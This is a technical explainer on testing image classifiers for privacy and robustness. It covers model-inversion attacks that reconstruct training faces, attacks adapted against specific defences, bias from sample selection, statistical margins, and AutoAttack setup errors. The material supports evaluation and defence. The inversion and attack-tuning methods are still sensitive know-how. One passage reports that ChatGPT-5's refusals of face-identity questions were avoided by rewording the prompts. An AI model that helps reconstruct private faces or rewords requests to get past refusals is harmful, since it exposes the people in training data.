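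2. The tester generates 2,000 random faces and keeps the 200 that the target model scores highest as the chosen person.
3. For each of these faces, the attack repeatedly adjusts the generator's input numbers to raise the score. It crops the face at random at every step, so that a high score does not depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.
4. The tester crops each finished face in 100 random ways and keeps the 50 faces with the highest average scores.
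5. A second classifier, the judge, labels these faces. It has learned to recognise the same people but plays no part in the attack. The leakage score is the share of faces that it labels as the chosen person.

Random guessing would score about 0.2% on FaceScrub, which has 530 people, and 0.1% on CelebA, where testers keep only the 1,000 people with the most pictures (30,038 images in all).

The generator supplies much of the detail in a reconstruction. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) deleted more than 97% of the pixels in every FaceScrub training image before training a network. The attack still scored 59.2% on this network, compared with 63.4% on a network of similar accuracy trained on complete images. An attack can therefore produce a recognisable face even if the network never stored a whole picture, as long as the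 network learned enough about the person to steer the generator.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

Most papers on defences against inversion use this attack with its published settings. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested whether the defences would still work after a few simple changes to the attack. They compared 13 kinds of model: an undefended network, nine with defences against inversion, one trained with MixUp, a common technique, and two with different strengths of adversarial training. They trained or obtained each kind for both datasets and two network designs, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, for a total of 52 models.

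One defence, NegLS, makes the network overconfident, which weakens the gradients that guide the attack. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the chosen person's raw score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that person. Once p is close to 1, the gradient almost disappears and the reconstructed face stops changing, even if it still looks like someone else. Struppek and colleagues had replaced cross-entropy with a different loss for this reason, but some defences also stall that version of the attack.

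Smith and colleagues applied the idea behind NegLS to the attack. They set the target for p at about 1.05 instead of 1, so the gradient is roughly p − 1.05 and never reaches zero. They also tried ordinary cross-entropy, and in both cases made the attack's initial steps ten times larger. The "adapted" columns in the table show the highest score among the standard attack and the two new versions, all on ResNet-152.

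| Model | FaceScrub, clean accuracy | FaceScrub, standard attack | FaceScrub, adapted | CelebA, clean accuracy | CelebA, standard attack | CelebA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 84.5% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 80.2% | 47.4% | 78.1% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 81.4% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
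| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% | 53.7% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 80.5% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 80.6% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| MixUp | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% | 89.9% | 25.6% | 66.8% |
| Stronger adversarial training | 89.1% | 43.0% | 63.2% | 74.8% | 26.6% | 36.4% |

MID and BiDO penalise the network for carrying too much information about the input image into its later layers. TL-DMI trains only the later layers on the private faces, RoLSS removes a connection that helps gradients flow, and Trap-MID plants patterns that mislead the attack. MixUp, which trains on blends of two pictures, is not a privacy defence.

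On FaceScrub, the adapted attack raised measured leakage for NegLS from 10.5% to 69.2%. The undefended network leaks 96.9% under the same attack, so NegLS still gives some protection, but much less than the standard test suggested. Trap-MID leaks 87.3% under the adapted attack, which is more than the undefended network leaks under the standard attack, though it is fairer to compare both under the adapted attack. The developers of NegLS had tried other losses and learning rates, but not cross-entropy together with a higher learning rate.

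Smith and colleagues also applied the new settings to IF-GMI, an attack that adjusts the generator's inner layers as well as its input, but leakage rose for only three of the 13 ResNet-152 models on FaceScrub. NegLS was again the most affected, going from 8.7% to 53.2%, while most of the other models leaked less than under the original IF-GMI settings. As with defences against adversarial examples, a tester has to tune the attack to each defence.

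### One defence on two datasets

Under the standard attack, MID cuts leakage on FaceScrub from 82.3% to 39.1%, but on CelebA the MID network leaks slightly more than the undefended one (47.4% versus 45.9%). Differences in clean accuracy do not explain this. The MID network is as accurate as the undefended one on FaceScrub and 4.3 points less accurate on CelebA, where its lower accuracy should have helped because less accurate networks usually leak less.

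The small increase on CelebA does not show that MID makes leakage worse. Torp and colleagues attacked the same MID network but compared it with a different undefended network, which scored 49.7%. Two undefended networks can thus differ from each other by more than the MID network differs from either. On DenseNet-169, MID did reduce CelebA leakage, from 50.3% to 41.9%, but clean accuracy fell by 12.6 points. A developer who had tested MID only on FaceScrub would have expected strong protection with no loss of accuracy.

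RoLSS shows why every leakage score should be reported with clean accuracy. Its 4.6% on CelebA is the lowest standard score in the table, but the network recognises only 53.7% of unaltered test images. The leakage may be low because the network hasn't learned much about the people.

The undefended network also leaks much less on CelebA than on FaceScrub. This could be because it is about 10 points less accurate on CelebA, because CelebA has nearly twice as many people to tell apart, or because the judge is weaker there, with 91.2% accuracy on real photographs compared with 96.9% on FaceScrub. The experiment can't separate these causes. Scores also don't carry over from one paper to another. Struppek and colleagues reported 80.6% leakage on CelebA for an undefended ResNet-152 with 86.8% clean accuracy, while Smith and colleagues measured 45.9% for a network with similar clean accuracy.

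### How the judge changes the score

Smith and colleagues rescored the same faces from the standard attack with a judge that had undergone adversarial training. Measured leakage rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for the FaceScrub network with stronger adversarial training, and fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for the undefended network. The undefended network therefore appears far leakier under the usual judge, but the robust judge reverses that ranking.

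Both judges are accurate on real photographs, at 96.9% for the usual judge and 93.3% for the robust one, so accuracy does not settle which to trust. Smith and colleagues treat neither as correct. They also used FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network, to measure the distance between each reconstruction and the person's real photographs, with a smaller distance meaning a closer match. The distance was 0.806 for the undefended network, 0.758 for weaker adversarial training and 0.849 for stronger adversarial training. These distances support the robust judge's ranking for only one of the two adversarially trained networks. The robust judge may overrate reconstructions from networks trained in the same way as itself.

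Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found signs of a similar problem with the usual judge. Because the judge is trained on the same task and photographs as the target model, an image that misleads one often misleads the other. The researchers showed each reconstruction to Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model from Google, alongside four real photographs and asked whether it showed the same person. For an undefended ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, leakage was 86.8% according to the usual judge and 30.3% according to Gemini.

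Ho and colleagues also collected reconstructions that did not show the right person. The usual evaluation classifier still labelled 89.0% of them as that person, but it matched only 0.9% of ordinary portraits to the FaceScrub names that the researchers had randomly assigned them. They conclude that many of the failed reconstructions contain patterns that fool both networks. Some of the difference could instead arise because a failed reconstruction may share the person's age, hair and face shape without being recognisable, while a random portrait usually does not share these features.

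Gemini also makes mistakes, but it was clearly closer to human judgement than the usual judge was. Measured against human judgement, Gemini wrongly accepted 15.1% of failed reconstructions, compared with 43.7% for the usual judge. In a separate check on 215 reconstructions where at least three of four people agreed, Gemini wrongly accepted 22.9% of the failed ones and wrongly rejected 4.8% of the successful ones.

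Smith and colleagues describe an inversion score as a lower bound on leakage, because a better attack could always recover more. That holds only if the successes the judge counts are real. A weak attack makes the score too low and a lenient judge makes it too high, so the standard figure is neither a lower nor an upper bound. The choice of judge can also change which defence looks better. On ResNet-101, TL-DMI's measured leakage was lower than RoLSS's with the usual judge (34.2% against 43.5%) but higher with Gemini as the judge (25.1% against 19.5%).

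### The link between robustness and reconstruction

Networks that resist adversarial examples tend to be easier to invert. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) reported this early on for CIFAR-10 in *Robust or Private?*, where adversarial training made reconstruction feasible with three kinds of attack. An ordinary network can rely on patterns too faint for people to see, and reconstructing these does not produce a recognisable face. A robust network has to rely more on features that survive small changes, such as the shape of the eyes and mouth, which are the features an attacker wants to recover.

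Torp and colleagues measured the link between robustness and leakage on 18 face classifiers, some undefended and the others defended with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. They predicted each network's leakage from its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack. At the usual budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was nearly zero for every network, so they used budgets of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001, all smaller than one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The predictions fit closely, with a pseudo-R² of 0.952 (1 would be a perfect fit). The result applies to robustness against far smaller changes than those used on the RobustBench leaderboard.

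To test whether the link is causal, Torp and colleagues devised a training method meant to reduce robustness. It slightly alters a picture of one person until the network labels it as someone else, then trains the network to keep giving the altered picture that wrong label. This rewards the network for using faint patterns. They trained ten networks on FaceScrub and applied the method to five, chosen at random. Leakage was 84% without the method and 6.5% with it.

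Leakage stayed low when Smith and colleagues adapted the attack, with the score on FaceScrub unchanged at 5.8%. But the network was so fragile that a perturbation budget of 0.00001, about one four-hundredth of a step, reduced its accuracy from 94.1% to 11.9%.

Torp and colleagues did not expect the link to hold for defences such as NegLS that interfere with the attack's gradients. Their published formula predicted poorly for the defences and training methods they had left out, with a pseudo-R² of 0.317. Smith and colleagues then fitted new formulas on 16 models and tested them on 32 others.

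| Attack and judge | Pseudo-R² on the 32 other models | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, usual judge | 0.598 | 28.1 |
| Adapted attack, usual judge | 0.655 | 20.5 |
| Standard attack, robust judge | 0.701 | 16.4 |
| Adapted attack, robust judge | 0.740 | 15.6 |

Smith and colleagues conclude that the link is general and that weak tests had hidden it. The improvement from adapting the attack supports this conclusion. The improvement from using the robust judge is less convincing, because a judge that relies on robust features is likely to score robust networks higher.

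An error of about 16 points is also large for predicting the leakage of a single model. On FaceScrub, TL-DMI and Trap-MID have almost the same robustness, with 0% at the two larger budgets and about 85% at the smallest. But under the adapted attack, Trap-MID leaks 87.3% and TL-DMI 45.9%. Both figures are lower with the robust judge, but Trap-MID's is still about twice TL-DMI's.

The reason for the link is not settled either. One explanation, inspired by *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), is that a model is easier to invert when its gradients point towards changes that the generator can make. Smith and colleagues measured this alignment directly, but it predicted leakage much less well than robustness did, with a pseudo-R² of 0.085 on the 32 other models. Both studies used only face classifiers for these predictions, so the formulas may not apply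 to other images.

### What the test needs from other datasets

Running this test on another dataset requires a public source of similar images for the generator, and the choice of source affects the measured leakage. When Struppek and colleagues replaced the FFHQ generator with one trained on faces from works of art, leakage for ResNet-152 fell from 92.7% to 73.1% on FaceScrub and from 80.6% to 39.6% on CelebA. Even these lower figures may be too high, since the usual judge is unreliable on such faces. When Ho and colleagues used an art-based generator with the IF-GMI attack, measured leakage was 72.5% with that judge and 1.6% with Gemini.

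Similar images exist for some subjects besides faces. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, reconstructed chest X-rays with a generator trained on a public dataset of similar structure. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, tested classifiers of everyday objects and military vehicles. They trained the generator in a separate step with many settings of its own. One of their attacks on a ten-class model took 12 to 37 hours in the two faster configurations.

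The second requirement is a judge that can tell whether a reconstruction reveals something private. Shumaker and colleagues trained theirs on images that the target model had not seen, which reduces the risk that both learn the same quirks. A general-purpose AI model can also serve as the judge if it can tell the classes apart and does not refuse the questions. ChatGPT-5 refused about 80% of Ho and colleagues' questions about matching faces until they removed the wording about identity. For images other than faces, testers must also decide what counts as a leak, because a recognisable tank may reveal what a classifier is for without revealing any particular photograph.

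A failed reconstruction on unusual images is therefore not evidence of privacy. Suppose a clinic trains a classifier on photographs of patients with severe facial injuries. A generator trained on ordinary portraits may be unable to produce such faces, so the attack would fail even if the classifier had learned a lot about the patients. An attacker with a more suitable generator might succeed.

A network can also resist inversion but still reveal which images it was trained on. Torp and colleagues shuffled the labels of FaceScrub's training images, so that each class mixed many people. The network memorised the labels of 99.6% of the images, but the inversion attack failed because no class had a single face to reconstruct. However, memorising random labels makes training images easy to identify by membership inference.

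Before relying on a low inversion score for a new dataset, the tester should check that the generator can produce images like those in the dataset and that the judge recognises real pictures it has not seen. The tester should also attack an undefended network trained on the same data. If that attack fails too, a low score for the defended network is not evidence that the defence works.

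## Testing on a chosen subset of images

To save computation, testers often attack only a sample of a dataset. On ImageNet, many use about 1,000 images, and users who import their own pictures may have only a few hundred. Random selection can shift a robustness score by several points, and choosing mostly hard-to-attack images can raise it by far more.

### Random draws of 1,000 images

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) measured both effects in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*. From ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, they kept the 19,025 that seven undefended networks all labelled correctly. They attacked each image using one network and checked whether the altered image also fooled the other six. This measures how well attacks transfer to networks the attacker did not use. A direct attack on undefended networks would succeed on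 nearly every image, so the study's figures are not robust accuracies.

They then drew 1,000 of the 19,025 images at random, recorded how often the attack transferred, and repeated this 10,000 times. The table covers adversarial examples made on ViT-L, a large vision transformer, and tested on ViT-B, a smaller network of the same type. PGD had a budget of 38/255, over nine times RobustBench's budget for ImageNet. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small ℓ2 change that produces a wrong label.

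| Attack | Lowest and highest of 10,000 draws | Average | Average, hard images | Average, easy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 61.7% to 74.0% | 67.2% | 52.6% | 86.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 20.6% to 33.4% | 26.7% | 12.3% | 56.9% |

The 12-point range for PGD overstates the risk in a single test because it spans the lowest and highest of 10,000 results. The average is 67.2%, and about 95% of random draws should fall between 64.4% and 70.0%. Even so, two laboratories that each draw 1,000 images could differ by up to about 4 points by chance alone.

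The last two columns give results for images that weren't selected at random. Ozbulak and colleagues defined hardness by dividing the network's second-highest class probability by its highest. An image with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 has a ratio of about 0.01, and one with 0.60 and 0.30 has a ratio of 0.5. "Hard" images are the tenth with the lowest ratios and "easy" images are the tenth with the highest, so on an easy image the network already gives a second class a probability relatively close to that of its first choice. When PGD examples made on ViT-L were tested on AlexNet, a much older network, 1.7% of those made from hard images transferred, compared with 88.2% of those made from easy ones.

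### Images that are easy to defend

The choice of images also affects tests of direct attacks. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, downloaded a million pictures from Flickr, 1,000 for each ImageNet class. Three undefended networks all labelled 434,337 of them correctly. After a PGD attack with a budget of 0.01, all three networks still labelled only 15,554 of those correctly, and these became the robust set.

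Under PGD at twice that budget, an undefended ResNet correctly labelled 0.0% of a random ImageNet sample and 45.0% of a sample from the robust set. The network and the attack were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of images. An undefended VGG network, which was not used to select the images, scored 0.0% on the random sample and 26.1% on the robust one, so images that resist attacks on some networks tend to resist attacks on others.

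The choice of test images can also make a defence look much better than it is. Pestana and colleagues tested a defence that applies random transformations, such as blurring and compression, before the ResNet classifies an image. Under a PGD attack at 0.02, accuracy with this defence was 4.1% on a non-robust set of images and 57.2% on a robust one. Pestana and colleagues warn that some published defences had reached nearly 100% accuracy on hand-picked images.

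A user can end up with attack-resistant images without running any attacks. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, scored ImageNet pictures by the strength of the edges and texture inside the main object. Pictures with small objects, weak texture or low contrast were easier to attack. For example, underwater photographs of sturgeon were generally easier to attack than clear ones taken above water. Transfer attacks succeeded more often on the lowest-scoring tenth of images than on random images, by 13.39 percentage points on average and by 12.24 points against adversarially trained networks. Liang and colleagues argue that blur should have a similar effect, because it removes fine detail and brings an image closer to the boundary between classes, but they did not measure blur separately.

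These differences do not depend much on the choice of attack. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) ranked images by the smallest change that alters their predicted label, and different attacks gave very similar rankings. A second attack is therefore unlikely to reveal that the chosen images are unusually resistant.

### How a user can flatter a model

Suppose a company has 1,000 photographs from its own cameras, 200 of them blurred. Its classifier has 65% robust accuracy on the clear pictures and 40% on the blurred ones, or 60% overall. If an employee deletes the blurred pictures because they look like bad data, the score rises to 65% even though the classifier is no better. The deletion is reasonable only if the product will also reject blurred pictures, and readers of the result need to know about it either way.

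Removing ambiguous pictures whose labels nobody can settle makes the test fairer. But a user who looks for them by checking where the classifier is unsure will also remove correctly labelled pictures that are easy to attack. Two people who label the pictures without seeing the classifier's answers can find the ambiguous pictures without this bias.

Testers also commonly drop every picture that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. Pestana and colleagues cite the argument that attacking such pictures is uninformative. Dropping them changes the score to the share of correctly classified pictures that the classifier still gets right under attack. With 75% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy, that share is 60%, so a tester who reports it as robust accuracy overstates the result by 15 percentage points.

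The mix of classes also affects the score. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) compared 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, using a certified score that estimates how large a change a network can withstand from its confidence. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the models and "dog" in the other four, while "automobile" was the strongest in ten. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), a small network with standard adversarial training had an average robust accuracy of 46.4% under AutoAttack, but only 16.8% in its worst class. Leaving out that class would raise the average to 49.7%. A user who imports mostly vehicles could get a high score from a network that is weak on animals.

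Repeating a test and keeping the best result also overstates a model's accuracy, even when every sample is random. If true robust accuracy is 60%, the best result from ten random sets of 200 images will be about 65% on average.

### How many images a robustness test needs

For a random sample of n independent images, the usual 95% margin on a measured accuracy p is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a classifier with 60% robust accuracy on 200 images, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or 6.8 percentage points, which gives an interval from about 53% to 67%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

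| Number of images | Margin at 60% robust accuracy | Highest plausible false positive rate after no false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.8 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | ±1.8 points | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | 0.03% |

The last column applies to membership inference tests, where n is the number of non-members.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 40.0% for one defended ImageNet network, measured on 1,000 random images. RobustBench reports 38.14% for the same network on its 5,000 images. The 1.9-point gap is within the smaller sample's 3-point margin of error, so sampling error is enough to explain it.

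*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) uses a more cautious bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the true accuracy is. With 5,000 random images, the measured accuracy is within about 2 percentage points of the true accuracy with 99% probability.

Testing two models on the same images, as RobustBench does, reduces the margin of error on the difference between them. Suppose model A labels 120 of 200 attacked images correctly and model B labels 110. If each model is tested on a different set of 200 images, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of 9.7 points and could easily be due to chance. If both are tested on the same images, and only A is right on 15 of them and only B on 5, the margin falls to 4.3 points, because the 180 images on which the models agree no longer add noise. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses this paired design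 on five random subsets of 200 images. However, the subsets could overlap, so they provide less information than five independent samples would.

These margins account only for random sampling error, not for a weak attack, flaws in the test set or a biased selection. If the company in the earlier example deletes its blurred pictures and collects 10,000 clear ones, it will get a precise estimate of 65%, but that figure will still be wrong for its cameras, which also take blurred pictures.

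### How many non-members a privacy test needs

In a membership inference test, the non-members determine how well the tester knows the false positive rate. A test with 200 non-members and no false accusations seems to show a rate of zero. But if the true rate is f, the chance of no false accusation among n independent non-members is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

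f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 200, this is 1.5%. It is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method that *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes as generally conservative. The margin formula for robust accuracy fails here because it gives a margin of zero when p = 0.

The difference between a false positive rate of 0.1% and one of 1.5% matters to anyone who acts on an accusation. If an attack finds 10% of members and one candidate in ten is a member, the higher rate cuts precision from 92% to 43%.

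Ruling out a false-accusation rate above 0.1% requires testing the attack on about 3,000 non-members without a single false accusation. That number is enough only if the attack's true rate is below 0.1%, and even an attack with a true rate of 0.05% has just a 22% chance of making no false accusations. Measuring a rate near 0.1% requires more non-members. With 10 false accusations among 10,000 non-members, the exact 95% interval still runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

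A user with only 200 non-members can report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5% or 10%, but this reveals little about the attack's most confident claims of membership, which the standard measure is meant to capture. Adding non-members from a different source than the members does not help, because the attack may then be detecting the source rather than membership.

### Repeated frames and several pictures of one person

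The formulas assume that each image is a separate piece of evidence. Neighbouring frames of a video break this assumption, because an attack that works on one frame will probably work on the next. So do several photographs of one person. If every group has m images, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between results within a group. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if every image in a group gives the same result.

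Suppose a user imports 200 photographs, ten each of 20 people, and ρ is 0.5. The effective sample size is 200/5.5, or about 36, and the margin of error at 60% robust accuracy grows from 6.8 to 16 points. Taking more pictures of the same 20 people hardly helps, because the effective size cannot exceed 40 at this correlation. One photograph each of 200 people would give a much more precise estimate.

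The problem can be worse for privacy tests. A test might make no false accusations on 3,000 non-member frames from 100 video clips. But if all frames in a clip get the same answer, the test has effectively examined only 100 non-members, and false accusations could still affect about 3% of clips.

Users can avoid the problem by drawing one image at random from each person or clip. To keep all the images, they can calculate the interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test data with replacement and measures how much the score varies. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) uses 2,000 such samples to give an accuracy under attack of 82.0%, with an interval from 78.3% to 85.8%. For grouped images, the bootstrap should draw all the images of a person or clip together, since drawing them singly would treat near copies as independent.

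### What to record with the score

The selection rule is the most important thing for a tester to report, because readers can't work it out from the score. The tester should state where the images came from, how they were chosen, and how many were removed and why. The tester should choose the rule before running any attack. If some removals are debatable, the tester should give the score with and without those images.

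Testers should report both the number of images and the number of separate people, objects or scenes in them. For a privacy test, they should give these counts separately for members and non-members. They should also give a 95% interval for each score. For the company with the blurred pictures, an adequate entry might read: "1,000 photographs drawn at random from all those taken in March, one per scene, none removed; robust accuracy 60%, interval 57% to 63%."

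Results for each class show whether a good average hides a weak class, but they need many more images than the average does. With 200 images in ten equal classes, each class has only 20, and a class score near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points. Even if true robust accuracy were 60% in every class, the lowest of the ten scores would be about 43% on average, purely by chance. A tester who finds a weak class in a small sample should collect new images of that class and test again before concluding that the classifier is weak on it.

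## Running a standard robustness test on imported images

Even a well-chosen set of photographs gives a false robustness score if the testing tool misreads it. Most such mistakes don't stop the program. The tool attacks the wrong range of pixel values or reads the wrong labels, then prints a plausible percentage. Part of AutoAttack also doesn't work on datasets with only two classes, because one of its formulas needs at least four.

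A hypothetical factory photographs metal parts and uses a classifier to sort them into "defect" and "no defect". Its test set has 2,000 colour photographs of 896×896 pixels, 200 of scratched parts and 1,800 of sound ones. The classifier takes 224×224-pixel images. It correctly classifies 180 of the scratched parts and 1,764 of the sound ones, so its clean accuracy is 97.2%.

### What the user has to supply

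A testing tool needs a loader that reads the pictures, a list linking label numbers to class names, and transformations that give every picture the right size and scale. It also needs a wrapper, which is code that lets the attack use the model. Most of this comes ready-made for the standard datasets.

ARES, a toolkit with 19 attacks and 65 robust models, uses ImageNet's validation images by default. According to THU-ML's *Attacking Image Classification Models*, anyone with other images has to write a dataset class and a matching transformation. The example command sets the crop, input size, interpolation method (how the program computes new pixels when it resizes an image) and label file. Users of the Amulet library, described in *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), convert their data to its dataset class and can then run every attack and defence in the library on it. The default settings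 give reasonable results for one type of network on CelebA or CIFAR-10, but they may not for photographs of metal parts.

Users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox specify more detail about the pixels. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) explains that the user declares the lowest and highest possible values, typically 0 and 255 or 0 and 1. The user can also give the wrapper a number to subtract from each pixel and a number to divide by. When Catal and Günther compared seven toolkits in June 2024, they listed only this one and their own AdvSecureNet as actively maintained.

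HEART, a library that builds on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, has a complete worked example in its guide *How to Simulate AutoAttack*. The code lists six labels, such as "Building" and "Oil Tanker", resizes the pictures to 224×224, scales them to between 0 and 1 and wraps the model. Robust accuracy is 0% on five pictures. But the example's "AutoAttack" uses ten versions of PGD instead of the standard set of four attacks, and its budget of 0.1 is more than six times RobustBench's budget for ImageNet. The guide also describes the pictures as VisDrone, while the code loads part of a different collection, xView. A user who copied the example could easily report an AutoAttack score that isn't comparable with those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

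### Pixel scales

Many networks work on normalised pixels. The program subtracts a mean m from each value x and divides by a standard deviation s:

x′ = (x − m) / s.

If the factory's loader does this before the attack, the attack changes x′ by up to ε, which changes the real pixel x by only sε. With s = 0.25, a nominal budget of 8/255 becomes an actual budget of 0.25 × 8/255 = 2/255. The factory would believe its classifier had resisted changes four times as large as those it was tested on.

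The error is much larger if the pixels run from 0 to 255 and the user still enters 8/255. The attack can then change each value by at most 0.03 of a brightness step. Saving the result as an ordinary image file rounds the change away, and robust accuracy is almost the same as clean accuracy.

| Pixel values the attack receives | ε the user enters | Largest real change, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
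| 0 to 1 | 8/255 | 8 |
| 0 to 1, then divided by 0.25 | 8/255 | 2 |
| 0 to 255 | 8/255 | 0.03 |
| 0 to 255 | 8 | 8 |
| 0 to 1 | 8 | 255 (any change at all) |

Normalising images too early can also make a classifier look worse than it is. The *AutoAttack* code (Croce and Hein, 2020) is written for pixels between 0 and 1. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, normalised pixels run from −2 (black) to 2 (white), with mid-grey at 0. An attack that clips every value to between 0 and 1 therefore turns black into mid-grey, a change of 0.5 on the original scale, which is far larger than the test allows. The classifier then fails on these damaged images, and the tester wrongly attributes the failures to adversarial examples.

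The remedy is to keep the pictures between 0 and 1 until the attack has finished and to put the subtraction and division inside the wrapper. Nicolae and colleagues' wrapper applies both automatically before any other operation. The tester should then compare each altered picture with its original on the 0-to-1 scale. The largest difference should never exceed ε, and in an ℓ∞ attack it is usually very close to ε. This comparison reveals all the scaling errors above.

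### Resizing and cropping

The factory has to shrink its photographs from 896×896 to 224×224 pixels, either before or after the attack. If it shrinks them first, as HEART's example does, the test assumes an attacker who can alter the small picture inside the factory's computer. If the wrapper shrinks them after the attack, the test assumes an attacker who can alter the original photograph.

With simple averaging, each pixel of the small picture is the mean of a 4×4 block of pixels. If no pixel in the block changes by more than ε, the mean cannot change by more than ε either, and an attacker can reach that limit by shifting all 16 pixels by ε in the same direction. In the ℓ∞ norm, a perfect attack would therefore do about equally well before or after the picture is shrunk, except on pixels that are already nearly black or white.

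The ℓ2 norm of a change, by contrast, shrinks when the photograph is reduced. Shifting 16 pixels by δ has an ℓ2 size of √16 × δ, or 4δ, but changes the small picture's pixel by only δ. A budget of 0.5 on the original photograph therefore corresponds to 0.125 on the small one. Two testers who both report an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 may have run tests that differ in strength by a factor of four.

An attack can also lose most of its strength if the tester computes it on the large photograph without the resizing step and shrinks the result afterwards. Many networks accept pictures of several sizes, so the user gets no warning. If the 16 changes in a block were +ε or −ε at random, their mean would typically be about ε/4 in size, so 8/255 would again shrink to roughly 2/255. Real attacks are not random, but they aren't optimized to survive averaging unless the wrapper includes the resizing step.

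Cropping can change the correct label. The ARES example sets the crop to 0.875, which keeps the central 87.5% of the width and height, or 77% of the area. This suits photographs with the object in the middle. If the factory's scratches occur evenly across the picture, the crop removes about 23% of them. The cropped picture then shows a flawless surface but is still labelled "defect", so a correct answer of "no defect" counts as an error. The easiest way to find this problem is to look at a few dozen pictures exactly as the network receives them.

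### Label numbers

A classifier represents each class by a number, and the tool must use the same numbering. Many loaders number classes by the alphabetical order of their folders, which makes "defect" 0 and "no defect" 1. If the factory's developers trained the classifier with the numbers the other way round, clean accuracy appears to be 2.8% instead of 97.2%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so it is at most 2.8%. Someone who looks only at robust accuracy will think the attack was very effective.

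A less obvious error occurs when the loader shuffles the pictures but reads the labels in their original order. The classifier marks 216 of the 2,000 pictures (10.8%) as "defect", and 10% of the labels are "defect", so its predictions match the labels by chance in about 0.108 × 0.1 + 0.892 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. A mediocre but working classifier could have the same score. Measuring accuracy separately for each class reveals the problem, because accuracy on pictures labelled "defect" drops from 90% to about 11%.

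### Why AutoAttack's DLR loss fails with two classes

The basic, untargeted form of AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio (DLR) compares the correct class's score, z_y, with the highest wrong score, z_other:

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z_1 − z_3).

The targeted form, which aims at one chosen wrong class t, is

DLR_t = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_1 − (z_3 + z_4)/2).

Here z_1 to z_4 are the four highest scores in order. The untargeted form contains z_3, so it needs at least three classes. The targeted form also contains z_4, so it needs at least four. The standard AutoAttack uses the targeted form, and Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) give the same minimum of four classes for it in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*

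Croce and Hein included the fourth score to keep the targeted loss from being constant. Suppose the scores are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first class is correct and the attack targets the third. With the untargeted denominator, the loss would be −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = −1. It would stay at −1 as long as the order of the scores didn't change, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. With the targeted denominator, the loss is −(5 − 1)/(5 − 0.5), or about −0.89, and it changes as the third score rises.

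Replacing the missing z_3 with z_2 causes the same problem in the factory's two-class test, because the loss is −(z_1 − z_2)/(z_1 − z_2) = −1 whenever the classifier is right.

DLR is useful in a ten-class attack because adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change its value. With two classes, a loss that is unaffected by added constants can depend only on the margin m = z_y − z_other. If it is also unaffected by multiplication, it can depend only on the sign of m. No such loss can guide an attack, because it stays constant until the label changes.

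### What to run with two classes

The factory can still run AutoAttack's other three attacks (Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, FAB and Square Attack) by listing them in the custom mode of Croce and Hein's code. It also needs to change the number of target classes, because the standard version tries nine wrong classes and the factory has only one. The version of FAB in Torchattacks, another attack library, defaults to ten classes.

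| Classes in the imported data | DLR attack to use | Target classes for targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1 |
| 3 | Untargeted | 2 |
| 4 to 9 | Targeted | One fewer than the number of classes |
| 10 or more | Targeted | 9 |

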